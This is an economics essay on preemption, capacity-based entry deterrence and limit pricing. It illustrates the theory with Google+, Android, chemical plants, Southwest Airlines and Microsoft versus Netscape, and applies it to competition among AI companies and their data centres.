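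With three or more firms, the race for second place can matter more than the race for first. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) models firms whose investment costs fall over time and whose profits shrink as more of them invest. If being second is much better than being third, competition for second place makes the second investment come early. A firm that wanted the market to itself for a while would have to invest even earlier and pay more. If being alone isn't much more profitable than sharing with one rival, no firm does this, and the first two invest at the same time. Two AI companies that release similar models in the same week may therefore be competing to avoid third place, though they may also have started from the same published research.

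Schivardi and Schneider (2008), in *Strategic experimentation and disruptive technological change*, drop the earlier models' assumption that firms know what the technology will be worth. In their model, a start-up uses a new design of unknown potential, and an incumbent chooses whether to switch to it. Switching insures an incumbent with a large market share, because neither firm can get far ahead when both use the same design. Such an incumbent may switch even if it expects the new design to be worse. An incumbent that is already losing customers has less to protect and tends to keep the old design, hoping for a lucky recovery.

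The start-up in this model has a better chance of taking over if its design does rather poorly at first, because the incumbent then adopts late. ChatGPT attracted enormous attention immediately, so Google had an early warning while its share of search was still very large. On this account, Google moved quickly into AI search partly to insure against chatbots replacing search, and it could have had good reason to do so without being sure that they would.

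### When a small lead ends the race

In the patent races that Fudenberg and colleagues model, where the prize is too small for two firms to compete for it profitably, a follower that can't overtake the leader gives up at once. It does so because, if both firms continued, the leader would eventually have enough experience to expect a profit even with its rival still competing, while the follower would still expect a loss.

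The follower has a better chance if it can make progress in secret. In another of their models, each firm must complete a fixed number of steps. In each period it can take one step, or two at more than twice the cost, and it learns what its rival did only afterwards. Suppose the prize is 20, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. The leader has two steps left and the follower has three. If the leader takes a single step while the follower takes a double one, they are level, with one step left each.

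The leader has to mix single and double steps, because the follower would catch up if the leader always took the cheap single step, and would give up if the leader always took the double step, so the extra cost would be wasted. In equilibrium the leader takes a double step with probability 4/7, and the follower gives up with probability 11/12 and otherwise takes a double step. If the follower had four steps left instead of three, it would certainly give up, because even a double step would leave it behind.

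When the firms are level near the end of the race, both take double steps. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found something similar in a two-stage race with random discoveries. The leader does more research than the follower, and both work harder if the follower catches up.

In the step-by-step model, the size of the lead that ends the race depends on how long firms can hide their progress. Halving the delay before rivals find out halves the gap a follower can make up. A larger prize won't bring back a follower that is two steps behind, but it leads a follower that is one step behind to start competing further from the finish. Winning is worth more to an incumbent if it also saves legacy profit, so an incumbent that is slightly behind should be harder to discourage than a challenger in the same position.

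Frontier AI looks much more like a race with leapfrogging. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each arguably had the best model at some point, and researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them that helps followers catch up. Several companies also earn substantial revenue at once, whereas the small-lead result holds only if the prize can't support two firms.

Riordan and Salant (1994) studied industries that repeatedly adopt new technology. If two firms compete fiercely on price, one of them makes every adoption, but the cost of staying ahead uses up all its profit. The result need not hold where price competition is weaker. AI companies have not settled into a pattern where one firm makes every advance, perhaps because their models differ enough that customers don't simply buy the cheapest. A small lead could still become decisive if each new generation of models cost so much that only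 one company could earn the money back.

### Google+ and the fear of Facebook

Google+ was Google's openly defensive attempt to build a social network that could compete with Facebook. PhocusWire's *A post mortem on the demise of Google Plus* quotes the original pitch to employees, "Create a social network or risk everything", from an investigation by the news site Mashable. Vic Gundotra, the project's chief architect, repeatedly made this argument in meetings with top executives.

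Google assigned far more people to Google+ at the start than it usually did to new projects. Buzz, its previous social product, had barely a dozen staff in 2010. Google+ had more than 1,000, drawn from other divisions, according to the Mashable extract in Slashdot's *Inside the Failure of Google+*. The service opened in mid-2011. SlashGear's *Why Google+ Was A Complete Flop* gives an estimate of $585 million for building it. That figure excludes the value of the work those employees would otherwise have done.

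More than 25 million people joined Google+ in its first month, Fortune (2015) reported, and SlashGear mentions an estimate of up to 90 million users by the end of the first year. But Google automatically created a profile for anyone who registered for a Google account. By 2015, according to an analysis that Fortune cites, fewer than 1% of the 2.2 billion people with profiles were true users, and only 3.5 million had posted at least 50 times in the previous 30 days. In *Inside the failure of Google+* (Snell, 2015), a former employee recalled doubts within six months because people weren't posting or coming back. Google closed the service in April 2019.

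Google+ came too late to preempt a rival. Facebook had almost 850 million monthly users by the end of 2011, according to *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust ruling in Meta's favour by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In patent-race terms, Google was well over two steps behind, and a firm that far behind should give up. But Google could afford to continue, and its managers believed that losing would endanger the whole company. *In the Plex*, a book on Google cited by Fortune (2014), described the project as a huge effort to catch up.

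Lateness only partly explains the failure of Google+, because Google had entered social networking early. It launched a network called Orkut in 2004, the year Facebook opened to Harvard students. Scientific American listed Orkut, Wave and Buzz as earlier efforts that had faltered by the time Google+ appeared. International Business Times reported that Steve Yegge, a senior Google engineer, called Google+ "a prime example of our complete failure to understand platforms" in a memo he published by accident. A platform is a product that other companies can build on, and Yegge thought Facebook's was much better. Hurrying could not fix that, and people had little reason to move to a similar network that their friends didn't use.

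Some of Google's spending on Google+ proved useful later. Business Insider's *Why Google+ failed, according to Google insiders* credits the project with laying the foundation for Google's single login and preparing the way for Google Photos.

The fear behind the project turned out to be exaggerated. Google lost to Facebook in social networking, but its search business kept growing for years. Social networks also changed. The court found that Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends and most of that time watching videos, where Google competes through YouTube. In the timing game, managers who underestimate what they would keep after coming second act as if the threat were real, so they move too soon or spend too much.

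This history is an imperfect guide to AI. People can try a new chatbot without persuading their friends to join, so a late entrant has a much better chance than Google+ had. Google's claim that its Gemini app has a billion users is some evidence of this. But Google+ also had impressive user numbers for a while, and how often people choose to come back is a better measure than user counts.

### Android and the fear of losing the phone

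Google bought Android, a small start-up developing software for mobile phones, in 2005. Its executives worried that another company would control mobile phones and, through them, people's access to Google Search. Eric Schmidt, who was Google's chief executive when it bought Android, testified in 2012 that the main concern had been Microsoft. By 2010 Google saw Apple as the threat, and Google executive Vic Gundotra told a developer conference that without Android, a single company's phone might have become everyone's only choice.

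Android took much longer to develop than Google+. The first Android phone went on sale in October 2008, more than three years after Google bought the start-up. Apple had begun selling the iPhone in June 2007, so Google was second to Apple in selling a modern touchscreen phone, even though it had prepared early for competition from Microsoft. Starting early still helped, because Google already had a team and much of the software when it learned from the iPhone what customers wanted.

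Google paid about $50 million for the start-up Android, according to press reports, but has not published the full cost of developing the software. It let phone makers use Android without a licence fee and shared search revenue with many of them. The defence also brought legal costs, including a €4.34 billion fine from the European Commission in 2018, partly for requiring manufacturers to install Google's search app if they wanted its app store.

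Android became the world's most widely used smartphone system in large part because it solved a problem for other companies. Phone makers needed a system that could compete with the iPhone, and Apple would not license its software to them. Smirnov and Wait mention that Samsung dropped its own system in favour of Android and that Sony made a similar choice. Google+, by contrast, offered most Facebook users nothing they lacked.

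The result also resembles the patient equilibrium of Dutta and colleagues more than a race that destroys everyone's profit. Customers differed enough in taste and income for Apple to earn a great deal from expensive phones while Android spread across many brands and prices. Google lost little by coming second, because it wanted people to keep using its search engine and did not need to sell phones.

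Google bought Android to protect its search engine, and Android secured Google's access to searches on phones so well that it became an antitrust problem. The US Justice Department persuaded a court that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, then asked for remedies that could have forced it to sell Android. The judge refused, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, so Google still owns Android.

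## Building computing capacity to keep rivals out

A firm can also try to keep a rival out by building more capacity than it currently needs. A challenger may decide not to enter if it expects the incumbent to use that capacity to flood the market. Economists call this entry deterrence when it makes entry unprofitable for a rival that would otherwise have entered. Courts worried about the practice before economists had a theory of it. Holt and Scheffman (1988), in *Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust*, cite Judge Learned Hand's ruling against the aluminium company Alcoa, in which he wrote that nothing had compelled it to keep "doubling and redoubling" its capacity before others entered. The data centres that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are building raise the same suspicion.

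### When spare capacity keeps a rival out

Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that established firms deter entry by holding enough capacity to make a newcomer unprofitable, and that some of this capacity may sit idle unless a rival enters. Customers then pay more than they would if the incumbent deterred rivals with low prices. Capacity deters entry partly because its cost is sunk. The incumbent can't recover the money by leaving the market, so it has more reason to stay and compete than if it could resell its plant at full price.

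In Spence's model, the challenger expects the incumbent to use all its capacity after entry. Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979; journal version 1980) examined whether the incumbent would want to. In Dixit's model, capacity deters entry only if it is sunk, the challenger can see it before deciding whether to enter, and it makes the incumbent willing to produce more once the challenger has entered.

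Suppose two firms sell a product whose price is 120 minus the total number of units sold. A unit of capacity costs 30 and produces one unit of output at no further cost. Each firm chooses how much to sell, given what the other sells. If neither has built capacity in advance, each sells 30 units at a price of 60 and makes a profit of 30 × (60 − 30) = 900.

Now suppose the incumbent has already built 50 units. It can't recover the 1,500 it paid, so selling from that capacity adds no cost, while the challenger must still pay 30 for every unit. The incumbent sells all 50, the challenger does best by selling 20, and the price falls to 50. The challenger earns 20 × (50 − 30) = 400, before any one-off entry cost. If that entry cost is between 400 and 900, the challenger stays out, although it would have entered if the incumbent had built nothing.

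Building 60 units would deter no better than building 50. If the incumbent sold all 60, the challenger could earn only 225. But with the challenger in the market, selling the last 10 units would lower the price and lose the incumbent more revenue on the other 50 than it added. The challenger can predict that the incumbent would leave those 10 idle. This result depends on how the firms compete. In *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, 2000), firms build capacity and then compete on price, and an incumbent that deters entry may hold idle capacity.

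In this example, a monopolist facing no threat of entry would build 45 units, charge 75 and earn 2,025. Those 45 units alone would limit a challenger's profit to about 506. The threat of entry therefore makes the incumbent build more only when the cost of entry is between 400 and 506.

| Challenger's entry cost | Units the incumbent builds | Outcome | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 400 | 45 | Challenger enters | About 1,013 |
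| 400 to 506 | Between 50 and 45, fewer as entry gets dearer | Challenger stays out | 2,000 to 2,025 |
| Above 506 | 45 | Challenger stays out | 2,025 |

At most, 5 of the 50 units are defensive, at a cost of 150. Most of the deterrence comes from capacity that a firm secure from rivals would have built anyway for its own customers. Small AI companies that can't compete with Google's data centres may be deterred mostly by capacity of this kind, and their difficulties are not evidence that Google has overbuilt.

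Deterrence isn't always wasteful. In Holt and Scheffman's numerical example, the plant that keeps the challenger out also halves the incumbent's running cost. Customers pay the same price as they would have after entry, and the total benefit to customers and firms rises from 5.5 to 6.5. If the plant had cost a little more, the incumbent would still have built it, but the total benefit would have fallen.

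### When it pays to hold back

Fudenberg and Tirole (1984) worked out when a firm should, for strategic reasons, invest more or less than it otherwise would. The answer depends on whether the investment would make the firm compete harder afterwards, and on whether the firm is trying to keep a challenger out or has to accept its entry.

| Incumbent's situation | Investment makes it compete harder | Investment makes it compete less hard |
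|---|---|---|
| It can keep the challenger out | Overinvest | Hold back |
| It must live with the challenger, and they compete on quantity | Overinvest | Hold back |
| It must live with the challenger, and they compete on price | Hold back | Overinvest |

In Dixit's model, the incumbent overinvests because being able to produce extra output cheaply makes it a tougher competitor. Fudenberg and Tirole called this the "top dog" strategy. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a plain-language guide, illustrates it with a firm that enters a market on a large scale to keep Sony out.

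Captive customers have the opposite effect. An incumbent that has used advertising to win many loyal customers is reluctant to cut its price, because the discount would also go to people who would have stayed anyway. A challenger can expect a milder response from such a firm, so an incumbent that wants to deter entry may do better with fewer loyal customers. Rasmusen (2001) points out that this depends on an unstated assumption in Fudenberg and Tirole's article that later advertising can't reach customers the incumbent has already won. Google's search profits could have a similar effect, since filling search with AI answers risks the advertising income from users who would have stayed anyway.

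If the challenger is in the market to stay, the effect of building capacity depends more on how the firms compete. When they compete on quantity, a firm that produces more leads its rival to produce less. When they compete on price, a firm with cheap spare capacity cuts its price and its rival follows, so both earn less. OpenAI and Anthropic are already in the AI market, where companies compete on price as well as quality. An incumbent that couldn't drive them out would therefore have a strategic reason to build less. Heavy building makes strategic sense only if it stops these challengers from growing or keeps new ones out.

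### What chemical companies did

Chemical plants are a good test of the theory because they are expensive, last for decades and make standard products. Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, studied 38 chemical product industries using statistical models of when companies invested, along with individual cases. Incumbents rarely built excess capacity in advance to deter entry, and generally invested much as entrants did.

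In *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (1987), Lieberman examined 39 chemical products and found that incumbents in highly concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer entered, but slowed down when another incumbent expanded. Similarly, the largest increases in AI spending came after ChatGPT had shown that a challenger could win a mass market. An incumbent that builds in response to a challenger may be defending itself, but it is too late to deter that challenger from entering.

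Gilbert and Lieberman (1987) found that building early also brought chemical companies no lasting gain in market share. One firm's investment made its rivals less likely to expand, but only temporarily. The main effect was to help companies take turns adding plants, so that they didn't all build at the same time.

DuPont seems to have done better. In the early 1970s, when it had 40% of the North American market for titanium dioxide, a white pigment, it began building a plant twice the normal size to keep its rivals from expanding. *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics*, by Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2010), traces DuPont's later dominance to this strategy. They computed how two firms would behave if each could add or remove capacity in large blocks and didn't know the other's exact costs. In their model, the firms raced to build when their products were similar, when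 capacity lost value quickly, and when they could recover some of its cost. They kept racing until one got ahead, and then both removed some of the excess capacity.

Recoverable costs encourage a race here, although Dixit's incumbent deters a rival because its costs are sunk, since both firms are already in the market and look further ahead. If neither could ever remove capacity, a race would leave both with a permanent glut, so neither would start one. Besanko and colleagues use this to explain why North American newsprint makers raced to add capacity and British brick makers did not. Newsprint makers could use their machines for other kinds of paper, whereas a brick kiln may collapse when someone relights it. When a rival announced a newsprint project, a company became more likely to finish its own, but a deterrent should have made it less likely to.

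AI chips resemble newsprint machines more than kilns, because their owner can run different models on them, rent them out or sell them. Besanko and colleagues' results therefore suggest a period of overbuilding in AI followed by cuts in capacity, possibly leaving one company larger than the others. However, the researchers found that the same conditions could lead to several outcomes, depending on what each firm expected the other to do.

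### How data centres differ from Dixit's factory

Scarcity makes deterrence easier than in Dixit's model, where the challenger can always buy capacity at the same price as the incumbent. Sequoia Capital described land, power and equipment as scarce, and the best chips are also in limited supply. Holt and Scheffman list overbuying an input as a way to raise a rival's costs. If large orders from the incumbent pushed the challenger's cost of capacity from 30 to 45 a unit, the challenger would earn about 156 instead of 400 against the incumbent's 50 units. A higher market price hurts a company less if it makes some of the input itself. Google is in that position because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs.

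Long-term purchases can work as a commitment too. Under a "take-or-pay" contract, a buyer pays for electricity or chips whether or not it uses them. This makes the cost sunk, so the buyer has a strong incentive to keep selling AI services even at low prices. But these effects last only until suppliers expand, and a chip maker has good reason to keep several large customers in business.

As demand grows, a plant large enough to deter entry one year may be too small the next. Suppose demand in the example rises so that the price is 140 minus the total sold. If the incumbent still sells 50 units, the challenger now sells 30 and earns 900. The incumbent could add capacity, but after entry it would use only about 57 units, and the challenger would still earn about 711.

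Ageing equipment also weakens the deterrent. If 20 of the incumbent's 50 units became obsolete, it would have to pay 30 to replace each one, the same price the challenger pays for a new unit. Each firm would again sell 30 units, and the challenger would again earn 900. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) report in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of servers over six years, and that Amazon shortened the period for part of its fleet in 2025 because of the pace of AI progress. Land, buildings and grid connections last much longer than chips, so they would make a more durable barrier.

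In the models of Spence and Dixit, investment eventually stops and the larger firm keeps its lead. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, showed that if demand grows or capital wears out, there is always another round of investment to compete for. The smaller firm then builds more than it would otherwise choose, to keep the larger one from claiming the next opportunity, and this makes it unprofitable for the larger firm to flood the market. Novy-Marx concluded that a leader can shut others out by flooding the market only if demand is fixed and certain and capital never wears out. None of these conditions holds in AI. Novy-Marx did not rule out other advantages that a leader could still have, for example if a service becomes more useful as more people join it.

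### How quickly a model loses its market

Zhang and colleagues also measured how long a trained model keeps its value. A model loses value only when customers find something better, because it doesn't wear out. The researchers used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from almost every AI company and easily switch between them. They multiplied the amount of text each model version processed by its list price to calculate its share of the marketplace's revenue. The data cover 358 versions from 41 model developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

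A version counted as frontier if it was among the most capable tenth of versions available at its launch. Its decline was measured from its fourth week, once customers had had time to adopt it. The typical frontier version lost half its revenue share in the next 12 weeks and three quarters in 20. After a year, it had about 4% of its original share left. Even Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had more than 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025, lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's launch.

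To find out who gained the lost share, Zhang and colleagues needed a group of models whose appeal to customers stayed the same, so they chose versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed. If the whole group lost share, the alternatives must have improved, and the data showed which alternatives were growing. Newer versions from rival developers accounted for about four fifths of the decline, and price cuts for almost none. The developer's own newer versions accounted for between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers moved between one developer's models. The estimate for rivals is fairly sensitive to the choice of comparison group, falling to 53% if the group includes only versions at least a year old.

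OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, and Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with negotiated contracts to switch more slowly. How fast customers switch also depends on the task. Frontier versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks but kept their share of translation work for the first year. A version can also lose share without losing much revenue. The marketplace grew so fast that the typical frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than in its fourth week. If the market had grown only as fast as the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic, its revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

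A better model is a poor deterrent, since a rival can expect to take most of its market within a year. A data centre is a stronger one because it can also run the next model. Much of what a developer learns carries over too. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this accumulated capability loses roughly 40% to 50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for a single model version. Rapid obsolescence may even make secure access to computing power more valuable, because a company that has to replace its models constantly can't risk running short.

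Their estimates also suggest that AI developers invest too little in capability, because the profit that a better model takes from rivals is about three quarters as large as the benefit that customers receive without paying for it. The calculation assumes that rivals don't change their strategies and leaves out harm from accidents or misuse, so it doesn't show whether the race is too fast.

### Renting computers to the challengers

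The large cloud companies rent computing power to the firms they would be trying to deter. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs. The following month, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. OpenAI had just committed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

In Dixit's model, the incumbent deters entry by threatening to use its capacity itself. It gives up that threat if it leases capacity to the challenger under a long contract. If it leases 20 of its 50 units, it has only 30 left to compete with, and the challenger has the 20 it needs.

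One reason to rent is that refusing may achieve nothing. If Google turned Anthropic away, Amazon or Microsoft could take the business, and Google would lose the rent without slowing Anthropic down. Like the threatened incumbents in Vickers's model, each would rather the others made the sacrifice. They don't even fear the same challengers. Amazon has no large search engine for ChatGPT to displace, so it has little reason to protect Google's by turning OpenAI away. (Some of the cloud companies also own stakes in the labs they supply, and so share in their success.)

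Renting out computing capacity can still give the owner some control. A cloud company can charge more when capacity is short, serve its own researchers first or keep its newest chips for itself. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts in October 2025, and OpenAI's agreement with Amazon followed within a week. A challenger that depends on one supplier is in a weak position, but the leading labs now use several.

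The long contracts also commit the challengers. A lab that has promised to pay for billions of dollars of computing will want to use it, just as Dixit's incumbent wants to use its factory. Such a lab resembles Novy-Marx's smaller firm, which builds early so that the larger one can't take the next opportunity. If the incumbents' investment deters anyone, it is more likely to deter smaller labs, which can't promise a supplier billions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic may then benefit from the scarcity of computing as much as the incumbents do.

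### Capacity as an option on future demand

A company may build ahead of demand because data centres take years to plan and connect to the grid. Suppose a site with a power connection costs 10 today, and there is an even chance that demand will boom in three years. A company would earn 40 from the boom if it had a site ready, and nothing otherwise. The site is worth 20 on average, so buying it makes sense even if the company has no rivals. The purchase gives the company an option to expand later, with no obligation to do so.

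A company may build computing capacity to deter a rival, which is profitable only if the rival changes its plans, or to keep the option of serving future customers, which is profitable if they turn up. A company buying an option should secure land and power first and wait as long as it can before ordering chips, which lose value fastest. A company trying to deter a rival needs finished capacity that the rival can see and expects it to use. Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. *Preemption with an endogenously sunk cost* (Ruble, 2019) found that when the price of capital fluctuates, the value of keeping options open outweighs the strategic reason to invest, and the firm delays completing its project.

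Alphabet's spending doesn't look much like an attempt to keep its options open or to deny rivals computing power. Most of its capital expenditure goes on servers and networking equipment, and a company that only wanted to keep its options open would buy less of this equipment. Alphabet also rents computing power to rivals, which a company trying to deny it to them would avoid. Demand from Google Cloud's paying customers is a simpler explanation for much of the building.

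Some spare capacity could still be defensive without deterring anyone. If most people suddenly preferred written answers to links, Google would need enough computers to serve them all or it would lose users to ChatGPT. If being prepared would save 40 of profit, as in Davies's example, and the chance of such a shift is one in four, the spare capacity has an expected value of 10 to the firm. This spending is defensive because a search engine that could never lose its users would not pay for it. It does not rely on deterrence, since the capacity would be just as useful if OpenAI never knew about it.

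## Low prices, bundling and free models

An incumbent can also try to discourage a challenger by charging less than it could. The economist Joe Bain described this strategy, known as limit pricing, in 1949. In the market from the capacity example, the price is 120 minus the number of units sold, and each unit costs the firm 30. A monopolist makes the most profit, 2,025 a year, by charging 75. If it charges 60 instead, it gives up 225 a year, which may be worthwhile if the lower price makes the market look unattractive to potential challengers.

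A challenger earns its profit after it enters, so it cares about the price then. An incumbent can change its price quickly, whereas a data centre will still be there when the challenger arrives. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*, agreed that a fully informed challenger would ignore a low pre-entry price, which leaves the incumbent no reason to charge it. They then examined what happens if the challenger doesn't know the incumbent's costs.

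### What a low price can reveal

Suppose the incumbent is either an ordinary firm, whose unit cost is 30 like the challenger's, or an efficient one, whose unit cost is close to zero. Only the incumbent knows which it is. The challenger sees this year's price, decides whether to pay 500 to enter, and, if it enters, competes for one year.

| | Ordinary incumbent | Efficient incumbent |
|---|---|---|
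| Best price if nobody could enter | 75 | 60 |
| Incumbent's yearly profit alone | 2,025 | 3,600 |
| Incumbent's yearly profit with the challenger | 900 | 2,500 |
| Challenger's profit after paying to enter | 400 | −100 |

The challenger wants to enter only if the incumbent is ordinary. A price of 60 doesn't prove that the incumbent is efficient, because an ordinary firm could also charge 60, losing 225 this year to save 1,125 next year by keeping the challenger out. So the efficient firm cuts its price to about 41. Copying that price would cost an ordinary firm 1,156, more than the 1,125 it could save, while the efficient firm gives up only 361 to protect 1,100. The ordinary firm therefore charges 75 and accepts competition.

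Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the price lets the challenger tell the two types of firm apart. The challenger makes the same entry decision it would have made if it had known the costs from the start, so the low price deters no additional entry. The efficient firm's customers still pay 41 instead of 60, because the firm has to charge the low price to avoid being mistaken for an ordinary one.

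In a pooling equilibrium, both types charge the same price. If the challenger already thinks there is more than an 80% chance that the incumbent is efficient, it expects to lose money and stays out unless it learns something new. An ordinary incumbent can then charge 60, as an efficient one would, and the challenger learns nothing from the price. Here the low price does prevent some entry, because the challenger would have entered if it had known the incumbent was ordinary.

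Pooling can also make entry more common. Suppose ordinary and efficient incumbents are equally likely, so the challenger expects to earn 650 before the cost of entry. That cost is 600 with a probability of 60% and 700 otherwise, and only the challenger knows which. If it knew the incumbent's type, it would enter against every ordinary firm and no efficient one, so it would enter half the time. If both types charge 60, it enters whenever its cost is 600, which is 60% of the time. The ordinary firm may still imitate the efficient one, because a 40% chance of saving 1,125 is worth 450 on average, more than the 225 it gives up. A low price is therefore poor evidence that an incumbent has kept anyone out.

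Real prices are harder to interpret than those in the example. *Equilibrium Limit Pricing* (Matthews and Mirman, 1983) adds random changes in demand, so that a price gives the challenger only a statistical clue. It finds conditions under which the threat of entry leads to both lower prices and less entry. *Oligopoly Limit Pricing* (Bagwell and Ramey, 1991) considers several incumbents that all know how costly their industry is. They can't coordinate a deception, and in the separating equilibrium they charge the same prices as they would without a threat of entry. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would also have trouble coordinating if they wanted to persuade newcomers that AI is cheaper to run than it is.

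A firm can also cut its price after a challenger has entered, to drive it out. This practice, called predatory pricing, often looks irrational because the incumbent loses money too. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, showed that it can be rational for a firm that expects several challengers, because fighting the early ones gives it a reputation that deters others. In AI, a price cut could be intended to drive out OpenAI and Anthropic or to deter future laboratories.

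### How airlines reacted to Southwest

It is hard to measure how firms respond to a threat of entry, because outsiders usually notice the threat only when somebody enters. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, solved this problem by studying the low-cost airline Southwest. Southwest already flew from Cleveland when it started flying from Washington Dulles. It did not immediately connect the two, but other airlines could see that it might. Southwest had an 18.5% chance per quarter of starting a route between two airports when it already served both, about 70 times the chance when it served only one.

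Goolsbee and Syverson examined seven major airlines' fares between 1993 and 2004 on 704 routes that Southwest threatened to enter. By the time Southwest was operating at both ends of a route, the incumbents' average fares were 17% lower than they had been two to three years earlier. After Southwest had been flying the route for a while, they were 29% below that earlier level. More than half of the fall came before Southwest flew the route. Fares began to drop about nine months before Southwest opened at the second airport, roughly when the airlines would have heard of its plans.

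Falling costs at the airports explain little of the early fare cut. It was still 15% after the researchers adjusted for the incumbents' fares on other routes from the same airports. The incumbents also did not cut fares at nearby airports, such as Chicago O'Hare when Southwest threatened to enter a route from Chicago Midway.

The airlines did not clearly add capacity, although Dixit's model would suggest that they would. The numbers of seats and flights showed no statistically significant rise, and the planes became fuller.

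The airlines' reason for cutting fares is less certain. On 223 other routes, Southwest announced its entry in advance, so the incumbents had almost no chance of preventing it. Fares on those routes did not fall significantly before Southwest arrived, which is what one would expect if the cuts on the threatened routes were meant to deter it. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out cuts of the same size on the 223 routes. Southwest had entered 533 of the 704 threatened routes by the end of 2004, so low fares usually did not keep it out permanently.

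The airlines may also have been buying loyalty. In a 2004 version of the study, Goolsbee and Syverson found suggestive evidence linking the cuts to frequent-flyer programmes. A passenger who has collected points with United has a reason to stay after Southwest arrives. Unlike signalling costs, building loyalty works even if the challenger knows everything about the incumbent and enters anyway. An AI company that offers a cheap year of service may hope for a similar effect, since habits and saved conversations make it less convenient for users to leave.

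### Microsoft and Netscape

In the mid-1990s, Microsoft gave away its web browser to defend Windows, its most profitable product. Most personal computers ran Windows, so developers wrote most programs for it, and people bought it because it ran those programs. Netscape's web browser, Navigator, released in December 1994, threatened this advantage. It ran on more than fifteen operating systems, and developers could write software that relied on Navigator instead of Windows. If enough of them did, customers could choose any operating system.

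The U.S. Department of Justice quotes Paul Maritz, a senior Microsoft executive, warning in April 1995 that browsers like Netscape's could become a real platform, "eating 'per PC' revenue" that would otherwise go to Microsoft. In June, Microsoft proposed that Netscape leave the underlying platform on Windows to Microsoft and build other products on top of it, but Netscape did not agree.

Microsoft then set out to take Navigator's users. The team working on its own browser, Internet Explorer, grew from five or six developers in early 1995 to more than a thousand in 1999, and development cost over $100 million a year. The first version was clearly worse than Navigator, but by late 1997 reviewers were divided over which browser was better. Microsoft had at first planned to charge for Internet Explorer, and Netscape earned much of its revenue from browser licences, but Microsoft gave its browser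 away. In 1997 senior executives rejected a proposal to charge for parts of the new version because charging would slow user growth.

Millions of people were happy with Navigator, and a free browser of equal quality would not have been enough to change that, so Microsoft included Internet Explorer with Windows and stopped computer makers from removing it. It paid AOL, then a leading internet provider, a bounty for each subscriber who switched to software containing Internet Explorer. It also gave internet companies space on the Windows desktop in return for promoting its browser. Most people used whichever browser came with their computer or internet service, because downloading another over a slow telephone connection took time and some skill.

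One innocent explanation for the free browser is that it let Microsoft charge more for Windows. If a customer will pay 100 for an operating system and a browser together, Microsoft can charge at most 70 for Windows when the browser costs 30, but 100 when the browser is free. Products that are worth more together are complements, and a company that sells one of them gains when the other becomes cheap. Microsoft would have gained just as much if Netscape had provided the free browser, but Thomas Penfield Jackson, the trial judge, found that Microsoft was not indifferent to which company provided it. Navigator made Windows as useful for the internet as Internet Explorer did, and Microsoft's costly effort to get its browser installed on Apple's computers could not have sold any more copies of Windows.

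Jackson also considered what Microsoft would have done without the threat to Windows, which is the test for defensive investment. He found that it might still have included a browser with Windows at no charge, as IBM had announced it would do with its own operating system, and might have spent close to $100 million a year on development, but that it would not have paid other companies so much to favour Internet Explorer over Navigator. So the most clearly defensive spending went on distribution, and much of the development might have happened anyway.

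In *Conclusions of Law* (2000), Jackson ruled that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly in operating systems, tried to monopolise the browser market and unlawfully tied its browser to Windows. He did not find that its marketing agreements were illegal exclusive dealing. In June 2001 an appeals court upheld the central finding on the Windows monopoly but rejected the charge of attempted monopolisation. It ordered a new analysis of the tying claim and overturned Jackson's order to break up the company. The Justice Department dropped the tying claim and settled the case that November.

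By then Netscape had lost. It had made Navigator free in January 1998, and AOL bought the company the following year. Microsoft had released four major versions of Internet Explorer between 1995 and 1997. It released version 6 in August 2001 but did not release version 7 until October 2006, almost two years after a new rival, Firefox, appeared. The lack of competition was probably not the only cause, since security problems and a troubled new version of Windows also occupied Microsoft's engineers. But the long gap is consistent with the threat having driven much of the earlier work. The browser stayed free throughout because Microsoft earned its return on it through Windows.

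### Free assistants and cheap subscriptions

ChatGPT has had a free version since November 2022, when OpenAI had no profits from an older business to protect. Google and Meta then had to offer their own assistants free or lose most potential users. Internet companies commonly give a product away to build a large audience and earn money from that audience later, whether or not they have an older business.

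An incumbent can keep prices low for longer than a new laboratory can. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta and Google can use advertising revenue to subsidise training and running their models, while laboratories that depend on subscriptions and developer fees cannot. A new laboratory must therefore expect to support many free users before it earns much, which discourages entry whether or not anyone intended it to.

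Google's free assistant is nonetheless partly defensive, because its purpose is to keep existing users. That would make sense even if no future challenger considered the price, so limit pricing is a poor description of it. Google is also doing more than making a complement to its search engine cheaper, because it would not be content for ChatGPT to provide the free answers.

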